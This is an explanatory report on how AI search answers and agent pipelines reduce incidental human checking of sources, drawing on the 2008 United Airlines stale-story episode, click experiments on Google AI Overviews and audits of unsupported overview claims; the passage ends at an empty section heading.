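# Loss of Incidental Human Verification When AI Outputs Feed Other AI Systems

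## What incidental verification is and where it happens

Incidental verification means noticing an error in a source while using it for a purpose other than checking it. A nurse looks up a dose and sees that the leaflet is ten years old. A student opens a paper to borrow its method and finds that a widely quoted sentence ends differently in the original. No one assigns this checking or counts the errors it catches.

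AI systems now do much of the reading that used to bring people to such pages. Search engines show a written answer above their links, and AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, feed their results to other agents. Fewer people open the sources, so fewer can notice problems in them by chance. How much this matters depends on how often those visits caught a problem, which is hard to observe, though most probably caught nothing.

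### An old story about United Airlines

The problem is older than language models. In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy protection. The company recovered, but the article stayed in an online archive that the Tribune shared with its sister papers, including the South Florida Sun-Sentinel. Shortly after 1 a.m. on Sunday, September 7, 2008, somebody opened it on the Sun-Sentinel's site. Traffic was so low that this single visit probably put a link to the article on the site's automatic list of most viewed business stories, according to Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008).

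Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, followed the new link at 1:36 a.m. Google News's *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) explained that the article had no dateline and that the Sun-Sentinel's page showed the current date above it, so the software indexed a six-year-old story as new. The first reader arrived through Google News three minutes later.

The story then sat there for about 33 hours, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). On Monday morning a reporter at a small Florida investment newsletter ran a routine search for "bankruptcy" and "2008", found the United story at the top, and posted a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals sit on trading desks around the world. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the minutes that followed. The summary went out at around 10:53,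 when the shares were at $11.85. At 11:00 they hit $3.00, 76% below Friday's close. Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, and the shares closed 11.2% down even though the story was known by then to be false.

The newsletter reporter could have seen the date when visiting the Sun-Sentinel page. Reader comments under the article were dated 2002, according to a Tribune statement reported by Freed (2008) in the Associated Press story *Site posts old story on bankrupt United*. Carvalho and colleagues note that the article also mentioned a share price of 97 cents, when the stock was trading near $12. But other details were misleading. The text placed the filing on "Monday morning", which was also when the reporter was reading it. The reporter thought the story was new because of the current date and a nearby item about Hurricane Ike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame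 in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

The reporter seems more likely to have read the story for its news and missed the details that showed how old it was than to have passed it along unread. Tribune said that nobody who passed the story along had bothered to read it (Out-Law News, 2008), but it was arguing with Google at the time over who was to blame. The newsletter's president called the summary an accurate rendering of the article, so somebody had presumably read at least part of it.

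The Sunday traffic shows that an error can persist even when people view the page. Tribune Company said that visits to the old story grew during the day, mostly through Google, yet the story stayed up. Either none of these readers noticed that it was old, or none of those who noticed told anyone who could act in time.

### Incidental and deliberate checks

Deliberate verification stopped the damage. This means any check that someone is assigned or decides to make, such as review, fact-checking or approval. Bloomberg's newsroom obtained a denial from a United spokeswoman and published it at 11:06, according to CJR (Carvalho and colleagues put the denial ten minutes later). When the phones started ringing, Richard Lehmann, the newsletter's president, searched Bloomberg for another outlet with the story and found none. Since his firm did not originate news, he concluded that something had to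 be wrong and asked Bloomberg to pull the item, according to McClatchy Newspapers' *How an online time warp blindsided United Airlines* (2008). Both checks began only after the price collapsed, and neither began with someone reading the archive page.

Deliberate and incidental verification differ in purpose, and the same click can serve either. A reader who opens a link because an answer looks doubtful is verifying deliberately, while one who opens it for more detail and happens to see an old date is verifying incidentally. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study that added AI answers to a news archive's search function, notes that once an answer is on the screen, readers may click for detail or for verification, and that the absence of a click may reflect satisfaction or disengagement. Web traffic logs record clicks but not the reasons for them, so nobody can convert a count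 of lost visits directly into a count of lost checks.

Organizations can plan for deliberate checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that handing work to AI agents moves verification around but doesn't eliminate it. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, the system has to keep evidence while it runs, and someone has to validate the result. A manager can assign and pay for each of these jobs. Incidental verification is nobody's job and isn't a step in the workflow, so it is easy to remove without anyone deciding to. But it may catch a kind of error that nobody thought to put on a checklist, because the person who notices it wasn't told what to look for.

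### How AI answers and agents work

An AI answer is text that an AI model writes in reply to a query, usually drawing on several web pages and linking to them. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, which Google places on its ordinary results page. According to Google's guide for website owners, the model first generates several related searches from the user's question. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The system then retrieves pages from Google's search index, and the model uses them to write a response with clickable links to supporting pages. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation.

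Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, say the links are meant to let readers trace each claim to a page. They split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The cited pages did not support about 11% of the claims: 4.1% conflicted with the cited text, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who does not open the page cannot tell it from a supported one. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear among the ordinary first-page results, so a reader scanning those results would not always have found them. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe the change as a move from choosing among sources to reading a single answer in one voice.

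The software may also work from a different version of the page than a person would see. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up web pages containing secret codes, asked commercial AI services about the codes, and checked their own server logs to see which requests arrived. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never returned text that a page displays only by running a script. If a site loaded its reader comments that way, the model would not have received the 2002 dates under the United story.

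The three services also answered from stored copies of pages, without showing how old the copies were. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep giving the old version for a day or more. Google's service was almost always current in a related test on public pages, so the delay comes from how a company builds its service.

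Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog. The tools might be web search, a code editor or an email account. A pipeline is a series of agents in which each works on the previous one's output, and a handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes an example, Anthropic's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and launches several subagents that look for information in parallel. They send back condensed findings, and another subagent handles the citations.

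Developers sometimes use "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. If a research assistant calls a summarizing agent but keeps control, OpenAI describes this as using an agent as a tool. The distinction matters little for tracing errors. If the summarizer drops the word "proposed" from a sentence about a new tax, the research assistant can repeat the mistake whichever agent is in control.

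### One claim on two routes

Suppose a trade newspaper reports a 6% duty on imported bicycles. Two months later the government raises the rate to 14%, and the newspaper adds a dated note at the top of the same page. A shop owner then needs the duty rate for next year's budget. The table traces the claim along a search route (publisher, search result, reader) and an agent route (publisher, AI answer, agent, report).

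| Point on the way | Search route | Agent route |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the page | The owner sees a list of headlines, publishers and sometimes dates | A search tool selects the page; no person sees the list |
| Reading it | The owner sees the page, with the note at the top | Software reads the page, or a copy stored before the change |
| Taking out the figure | The owner copies it with the page still open | A model writes "the duty is 6%" and attaches a link |
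| Passing it on | The owner types it into the budget | An agent puts the sentence into a cost estimate, and another agent turns the estimate into a report |
| Using the result | The owner's accountant may ask where the figure came from and open the page | The owner reads the report and may open the link, if it has survived |

On the search route, the owner has three chances to see some of the source before using the figure, and the accountant has another. The owner was not trying to check the duty on any of those occasions. On the agent route, a person can see the page only by choosing to at the very end, when the figure is already in a finished document that gives little reason to doubt it.

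The search route is less safe than the table may suggest, because many people take a figure from the preview text under a search result and never open the page. An agent that fetches a fresh copy might also read the note at the top more reliably than a hurried shop owner would. The agent route removes the person's chance to notice an error, but it does not make an error certain.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents and found 224 in which people could not tell where information came from or whether a human had checked it. In 40 of those, the system was highly autonomous, and people received the final output of a chain of steps that none of them had watched. Reporters and campaigners decide which failures become public, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. In one case, which resembles the bicycle example,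 Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying their websites without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailer's own site. A shopkeeper who types in a listing sees the price and stock while typing. Shoppers saw an ordinary merchant listing and could not tell that no merchant had looked at it.

### A simple model of detection

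A little arithmetic helps to show when lost visits matter. The model below is only an illustration, and its values are made up. Let N people meet a claim that is wrong. A share v of them open the source, each visitor has a chance d of noticing the error, and each person who notices has a chance r of reporting it to someone who can correct it. The chance that any one person both notices and reports is then v × d × r. The chance that all N people fail to do so is (1 − vdr)^N, which leaves

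chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − vdr)^N.

With d = 0.02 and r = 0.01, one visitor in fifty notices the error and one in a hundred of those says anything. The table varies the share who open the source.

| Share who open the source (v) | People who notice, if N = 10,000 | Chance of a report, if N = 10,000 | Chance of a report, if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | about 55% | 0.8% |
| 0.24 (a cut of 40%) | 48 | about 38% | 0.5% |
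| 0.01 | 2 | about 2% | 0.02% |

The cuts in v are plausible. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%, and Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. The values of d and r are much less certain, because few people have tried to measure how often ordinary readers notice errors.

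The loss depends heavily on the size of the audience. If a million people meet the claim, the chance of a report is still about 86% when only one in a hundred opens the source. The report takes longer to arrive, however, because there is on average one for every 500,000 people who meet the claim, compared with one for every 12,500 when v = 0.4. A claim that only 100 people meet had almost no chance of being corrected this way even when 40 of them opened the source. Many reports that agents write for a single company or customer have audiences that small or smaller. With these values, the loss is largest for claims with medium-sized audiences, the kind that used to be corrected about half the time.

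The model overstates how much large audiences help detect errors, because it treats visitors as independent. Every visitor to the Sun-Sentinel page saw the same misleading date, and when an error is well hidden, the thousandth visitor is unlikely to catch what the first hundred missed. The model also holds d fixed while v falls, which is doubtful. If the people who stop clicking only wanted a quick fact, those who still click will be more attentive on average, and the product of v and d will fall by less than v does. In the extreme case, none of the lost visitors would have noticed anything, and detection does not fall at all. The objection that most visits never checked anything therefore depends on how attentive the lost visitors were, which only evidence about readers can settle.

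Incidental verification has two benefits here. First, it protects readers who visit the source and notice the error, even if they don't report it. This benefit shrinks in proportion to visits. With 10,000 people and v = 0.4, eighty avoid the mistake, and a 40% cut in visits leaves forty-eight. Second, it can get the source corrected for everyone else. Before the cut, the other 9,920 people notice nothing and depend on one of the eighty reporting the error and on the publisher acting on the report. With r at one in a hundred, most people who notice the error help only themselves.

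AI answers especially complicate correcting the source. If the page is wrong, a single report can still get it fixed, although services that answer from stored copies may repeat the old text for another day. But if the model has misread a correct page, the publisher has nothing to correct. A reader has to open the source, compare it with the answer, and complain to the company that runs the AI system.

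## How many visits to sources AI answers remove

The best evidence on how many people stop opening sources comes from a randomized experiment on ordinary Google users. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 American adults to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension logged searches, clicks and scrolling, and changed the results page for some participants.

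Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. For the other 295, it redirected every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

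Earlier estimates mostly compared traffic before and after Google introduced overviews, or compared searches that trigger an overview with searches that don't. Factors other than the overview can affect both comparisons. For example, a question that triggers an overview may be one that a single sentence can answer, so people might have clicked less on it anyway. The extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one.

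### Clicks with and without an overview

The main measure was the organic click, a click from the results page to an outside website that has not paid for its placement. Clicks on links inside an overview count too, so the figures account for the visits that overviews send to websites. The table gives the averages from the April draft, which covers 70,132 searches.

| Kind of search | Organic clicks per search, overviews shown | Organic clicks per search, overviews hidden |
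|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Google's AI Overviews cut clicks by about 38% on the searches where they appeared. They also raised the share of zero-click searches, those after which the person opens no outside website, from 54% to 72%. So more than half of these searches would have ended without a visit even without an AI answer.

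The last row of the table is a placebo test, covering searches where the extension had nothing to hide. A large difference there would have meant that the two groups behaved differently for some other reason, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The researchers later swapped the groups' treatments, and clicking changed in the expected direction each time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

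A June revision of the paper reports 39.8% fewer clicks (0.37 per search against 0.62), according to the advertising trade site PPC Land. The small change from the April figure doesn't affect the argument.

The sample in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) was limited to people who used Chrome on a computer, and the researchers excluded those who rarely browsed. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, but their preregistered plan estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points, and each group had at least twice that many.

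The larger gap in the evidence is on phones. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, expects the losses there to be worse. This is a guess by a critic of Google who discussed the paper publicly with one of its authors, but a reasonable one, because a phone screen has less room for ordinary results below an overview.

### What people thought of the change

People rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things almost the same whether or not they saw overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to publishers without measurably benefiting users. The ratings are weak evidence about errors, though, because someone who reads a wrong figure in an overview and believes it has no reason to be dissatisfied.

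Many members of the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or added another one that restored the plain results page. Those who stayed, presumably the people who minded least, rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale than the control group did. They made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all kinds of search. Because so many people left, Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory. They also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which if anything overstates the group's clicks per search.

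### Which visits disappear

Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search below a top-placed overview, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview.

These results don't show that moving overviews down the page would bring the visits back, because Google did not place them at random. People clicked more on searches with a low-placed overview even when they could see it, which suggests that these searches involved different questions, perhaps ones that needed a longer read. Measuring the effect of placement would require an experiment that moves the same overview up and down the page.

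The type of question matters more for incidental verification. The June revision sorts searches into informational (looking for facts), navigational (looking for a particular site) and transactional (looking to buy or do something). Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones, according to Search Engine Journal. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search. It had no measurable effect on the other two types, although those samples were smaller.

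The lost visits were therefore mostly by people looking for information. Someone using Google to reach a bank's login page was unlikely to spot a misquoted study. If 53 of every 100 informational searches produce an overview and each overview removes 0.26 clicks, about 14 visits are lost per 100 such searches.

Some people also gave up more visits than others. Hiding overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who had said beforehand they were comfortable with AI tools, and about 0.15 among the rest. The effect was larger for people over 37. Trust in AI-generated information made no statistically clear difference, so the experiment doesn't show that the lost visits came mainly from people who trust AI answers the most.

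### The loss across all searches

Most searches in the study produced no overview, so the overall loss is much smaller than 38%. In the April figures, about 42 of every 100 searches produced an overview.

| Searches | Visits with overviews shown | Visits with overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 42 with an overview | 42 × 0.38 = 16.0 | 42 × 0.61 = 25.6 |
| 58 without one | 58 × 0.63 = 36.5 | 58 × 0.63 = 36.5 |
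| All 100 | 52.5 | 62.2 |

About 10 of roughly 62 visits are lost, or 16%. Both columns use the control group's click rate for searches without an overview, since the extension changed nothing in those searches.

For an individual, the loss is small, at roughly one page visit every other day. Among participants who stayed for the full two weeks, people in the control group made about 98 searches each. Those who saw no overviews opened 7.6 more pages per person from the searches that would have produced an overview.

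The share of searches that show an overview was about 18% in browsing data from March 2025 and about 42% in this experiment less than a year later. Companies that track search results have since found overviews for most of the phrases they check. In September 2026, one of them found overviews for 78.3% of phrases without a brand name and 73.3% of those with one, according to Search Engine Journal. But these companies count each phrase on a list they choose once, while people search for some phrases millions of times and others only once, so these percentages are not shares of all searches.

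If overviews appeared on 70% of real searches and each had the same effect as in the experiment, about 16 of the 62 visits per 100 searches would disappear, a 26% drop. That estimate is probably too high, because overviews have been spreading quickly to searches for brands. Many people who search for a brand want a particular site, and they tend to click through to it with or without an overview.

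### A second experiment and Pew's browsing records

A second randomized experiment reached similar results a few months later. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* in August 2026. Their 1,100 participants used Google in their everyday browsing. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. In the Agarwal and Sen experiment, hiding overviews raised that share by 10 points across all searches, from 40% to 50%.

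The experiments differ more on AI Mode. Giving people only AI Mode cut the share of searches with a click by 18.8 points in the second study and by 10 points in the first. Heavy dropout and the counting of whole conversations make the first figure less reliable. In the second study, people also trusted what they found on Google less, and the share who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 points, so some of the visits lost from Google may have happened through Bing or DuckDuckGo instead.

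The Pew Research Center's figures come from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026), an observational study that followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of the search and each person's habits.

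Google called the Pew study's methods flawed and its set of searches skewed, according to PPC Land. One weakness in the design is that the researchers retrieved the results pages in April, some weeks after people had made the searches, so a page with an overview in April may not have had one in March. Such errors would usually make pages with and without overviews look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the one Pew found.

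Pew's percentages are far below the experiment's, where 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one outside visit. Pew looked only at the next page a person opened, so someone who refined a search before clicking a result was first recorded as continuing to search. The participants also differed, since Agarwal and Sen selected active desktop users. The relative falls are closer, at nearly half in Pew's data and about 40% in the experiment. The experiment is the better guide to how much of the fall overviews cause, because Pew could not assign them at random.

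### Links inside the answer

A reader looking for the source of a sentence in an overview will usually start with the links beside it. In Pew's data, people clicked one of these links on about 1% of visits to a page with an overview. Pew looked for the first three cited links, which were all that were visible on a computer without another click. A phone might show none until the user tapped to see more.

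Agarwal and Sen's participants used the links somewhat more. Radsch reports that citations produced about 7% of the outbound clicks on searches with an overview, while Agarwal and Sen themselves report about 8% of all clicks. At 0.37 clicks per search, 7% is two or three clicks on a cited source for every 100 searches with an overview.

Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, while the 7% is a share of clicks, so they can't be compared directly. If people click a cited link on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%, cited links get about one click in nine, or 11%, which roughly agrees with the 7%.

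Some sites can do better. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the features to see how its traffic would change. Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks at the same time, in which case some of the 21% would have arrived without any AI answer. The estimate also comes from a single site, so other sites should not be expected to get the same result.

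In December 2026 Google began showing website owners how many clicks its AI features send them. It says that half of the sites appearing in those features every day have a higher click-through rate (the share of a site's appearances that lead to a click) there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of sites and found that most did not have a higher rate, but warned that they were not a fair sample. The new reports record only the clicks that came from an AI feature, so they can't show how these compare with the visits that never took place.

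The few clicks on cited links can't replace the lost visits, but each may be more useful for catching mistakes than an ordinary visit. Xu and colleagues often found that a cited page was missing from the ordinary first-page results. In those cases, the link in the overview may be the only convenient way to compare the answer with its source. Readers also click from a particular sentence, so they know what the page is supposed to confirm.

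### Totals for countries and publishers

Public debate uses much larger numbers. UCLA Anderson Review reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that about 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. That is not the share of visits AI has removed, because many searches end without a click even when no AI overview appears. In the Agarwal and Sen experiment, half of all searches by people who saw no overviews ended without an outside visit. Many searches are for the time in another city or the spelling of a word, and some people rephrase the question instead of clicking.

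Chartbeat, whose software counts readers for publishers, recorded a 40% fall in referrals from Google between July 2025 and July 2026. A referral is a visit that arrives through a link on another service. The experiment's June estimate was also 40%, but it measured how much clicks fall when an overview appears, compared with the same kind of search without one. Chartbeat's figure is the change over a year in all visits from Google to Chartbeat's customers, including those from searches without an overview.

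The arithmetic above suggests that overviews alone are unlikely to have caused the fall in Chartbeat's data. Going from no overviews to overviews on 42% of searches removes about 16% of visits, and overviews were already common by July 2025. The rest of the fall could come from overviews spreading to more searches, from news sites losing a larger share of visits than the average site, or from changes in how Google ranks and recommends articles. The yearly total doesn't show how much each contributed.

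Some of the most cited declines in search traffic also began before Google launched AI Overviews, so AI Overviews cannot have caused the early part of those declines. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews launched in May 2024, two years into that period.

Figures from marketing firms have a similar problem. According to PPC Land, Seer Interactive found that click-through rates on searches with an overview fell 61% for organic results and 68% for paid advertisements at 42 client organizations between June 2024 and September 2025. In the experiment, overviews had no measurable effect on clicks on advertisements. Something besides the overviews was therefore probably lowering Seer's figures, such as a change in which searches produced an overview or in other material on the page.

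People can also skip Google altogether. Between October 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search first to paying subscribers, then to free users with an account, and finally to anyone. PPC Land reports that a study of household browsing used these dates to estimate that wider access cut traditional searches by 9.4%. Experiments on Google's results page miss the visits lost this way, because the people searching never open that page. These losses lower a publisher's referral count, but a national zero-click rate leaves the searches out.

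Adding these percentages together could count the same search more than once, because a search that ends at an overview may be part of SparkToro's 68%, Chartbeat's 40% and the experiment's 40%. Other visits appear in only one of the three figures.

The change also varies a lot by site. A University of Washington study, covered in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), found that overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by only about 5%. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that overviews raised the number of comments on Reddit by about 12%, although AI Mode largely removed the gain.

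### Google's reply

Google maintains that websites have lost few visits and that the visits they still get are better. It reports in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks have been "relatively stable" from year to year. Liz Reid, the company's head of Search, has said that overviews mainly reduce "bounce clicks", in which a person opens a page and immediately leaves. Google has not released data that would let outsiders check these claims.

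Total visits to sources can stay stable even if every AI overview reduces clicking, as long as people search more. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* reports an experiment from the autumn of 2024, in which the Washington Post added AI answers to its own site's search for 10,922 of 37,561 readers. Articles read per search fell by 18.2%, but articles read per person rose by 5.9%, which implies that people searched nearly 30% more often.

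The same thing did not happen on Google, at least within two weeks. People who saw overviews made about five more searches than people who did not, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so this estimate alone can't distinguish a real increase from chance. Visits per person are a more direct measure, and they fell. The drop of 7.6 pages already includes the effect of any extra searching. Habits could still change over a longer period. The Post's answers also linked only to its own articles, whereas Google's compete with the sites they draw on.

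The claim about quality matters more here because if overviews removed only visits in which people glanced at a page and left, few chances to notice an error would disappear. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared the visits people made with overviews shown and hidden. They found no measurable difference in the share that returned to the results page, the share that ended within ten seconds without any activity, or the time spent on the site. About four in ten clicks led back to the results page in both groups, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

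The test is less sensitive than it looks, because it compares whole groups. With overviews hidden, people made 0.62 clicks per search, of which perhaps 0.37 would have happened anyway. Overviews remove the other 0.25, about 40% of the total. If 18% of the surviving visits and 30% of the removed ones ended within ten seconds, the average with overviews hidden would be about 23%. The 12-point gap between the two kinds of visit would then appear as only a 5-point gap between the groups. The test should still have shown a large difference in quality, but it might have missed a small one.

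So the lost visits were probably not mostly bounces, and error detection probably falls more nearly in proportion to the lost visits than Google's account implies. But time on a page is a weak measure of attention to errors, since a person can spend four minutes reading an article and never look at its date. The figures also give some support to Google's account, because nearly one visit in five ended almost immediately with or without an overview.

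### Visits with no reader

Website owners may not notice how many readers they have lost, because their servers also record a request when an AI system fetches a page. Some of these requests come from crawlers that collect pages to train a model or build an index. Others come from agents or chatbots that need the page to answer a question someone has just asked. If an article loses a thousand visits from people but programs fetch it a thousand more times, the total number of requests stays the same.

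Many publishers count readers with a small script that runs in the visitor's browser, so simple programs that never run the script aren't counted. Given what Chen and colleagues found, such a count would probably leave out fetches by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An agent that operates an ordinary browser is harder to tell from a person because it can run the script, scroll down and follow a link. The publisher may record it as an engaged reader.

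The crawl-to-referral ratio is one measure of the imbalance. It divides the number of pages an AI company's software requests by the number of visits its products send back. If a chatbot company's crawler requests 5,000 pages from a site and its chatbot sends five readers, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, publishes these ratios.

The ratio does not measure how many readers the publisher lost. The crawler may have collected thousands of old pages that nobody would have opened that month. But a service that answers from stored copies can fetch a page once and use it in ten thousand answers, some of which replace a visit. A company could also lower its ratio by crawling less often, without sending any more readers to the site, and its answers would then use older copies.

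Software that fetches a page can still help catch an error if someone has built it to compare dates or look for a correction notice. Google's crawler reached the old United Airlines story before any Google News reader did, but it indexed the story as new.

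## What readers check on a source page, and how often

A person who opens a page to find one fact also sees the context around it, such as the date, the publisher's name or a sentence that limits the claim. An AI answer usually gives the fact but leaves most of this context on the linked page. How much readers lose depends partly on how often AI answers are wrong and partly on whether readers paid attention to the context before.

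### What a page shows and a summary can drop

The date is the simplest example. In March 2026, a Google AI Overview gave 10:30 p.m. Eastern time as the scheduled end of that year's Oscars ceremony. Xu and colleagues found that time on a cited page about the 2025 ceremony. Another cited page gave only the show's usual length, about three and a half hours. The 10:30 estimate may have been close, but a reader who opened the first page could have noticed that the page was about the wrong year.

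A page also shows who published it, which may suggest why. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested students with a National Mining Association YouTube video, "The Importance of Advanced Coal Technologies", and an article about treating cancer with baking soda from a cancer clinic's own website. A summary could repeat the main points of either one without naming the publisher. Knowing the publisher doesn't settle whether a claim is true, and the test's designers accepted anything from low to high trust in the coal video, but only low or very low trust in the clinic's article.

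AI answers can leave out the details that would show a reader that a source is a joke or hoax. To test whether AI answers were easy to manipulate, the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and claimed to have won a South Dakota championship that did not exist. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that a day later Google listed Germain first and cited the victory. Someone who opened the post would probably have noticed that Germain owned the website.

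AI answers sometimes copy a figure correctly but apply it to the wrong group. Aral and colleagues describe a Google AI answer that linked having an abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and 2.4 times the usual risk of heavy bleeding after birth. The study had found these higher risks in women who chose not to have an abortion. A reader who checked only the figures would have missed the error; catching it required checking which groups the study compared.

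A summary can also omit uncertainty in its source. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. One of the pages it linked to, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987, so a visitor could have seen that the year was uncertain. The museum opened in May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day.

In other cases, the page doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. One overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues said that Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another overview, described in the Miami Herald article, said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organization's list of members, which included Ma.

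Readers can notice an error without visiting a source page. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, read that the widow of the wrestler Hulk Hogan might sue over his death, and asked Google when Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of the death, but a Daily Mail headline just below it mentioned the mystery surrounding it. Punwasi wanted a date and wasn't checking Google's accuracy, so this was incidental verification on the results page. It depended on the headline appearing alongside the overview. If an agent had run the search and passed on only the answer, Punwasi would have had to rely on the earlier news story to notice that something was wrong.

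### How often overviews go beyond their sources

The audit by Xu and colleagues gives the most detailed estimate of how many errors there are for readers to catch. For 40 days in March and April 2026, their software searched Google for 55,393 queries taken from its public lists of trending searches in the United States, starting a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Google showed an AI overview for 7,583 of the queries (13.7%).

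The researchers downloaded the pages each overview cited. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. It could check 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages say | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
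| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with one another | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | None of the retrieved text mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims together make up the 11.0% that the cited pages did not support. There were 10,816 of these claims in 7,491 overviews, or about 1.4 of the 13 claims in an average overview. About 42% of the overviews had none, and the rest averaged about 2.5 each.

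A claim that the cited pages don't support may still be true. One overview listed the ticketing site AXS as a seller of tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but it may still have been selling them. Weather searches produced many unsupported claims because forecast pages change constantly. The researchers downloaded the pages hours or days later, when they could show a different temperature from the one Google had correctly reported.

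The researchers also did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%, or 0.7 claims per overview. That assumption is generous, so the true rate for these searches is probably higher.

The number of unsupported claims per overview may be higher than 1.4, because two people who checked a sample of 100 overviews found that the model had missed about one fact in six while splitting up the text. A claim copied faithfully from a wrong or outdated page also counts as supported. The Oscars ending time was one such claim, since the model labeled it vague. The queries were also unusual, since all were trending and about half were about sports.

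A reader who opens the right page can see that it contradicts the overview, but finding that a claim is missing from all the cited pages means checking every one, and the median overview cited eight. There was about one conflicting claim for every two overviews, and many readers who clicked one link would have opened a page that didn't show the conflict. The cited site's reputation would not have helped much either, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between the quality of sources and how well they supported the claims.

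### How often the answers are wrong

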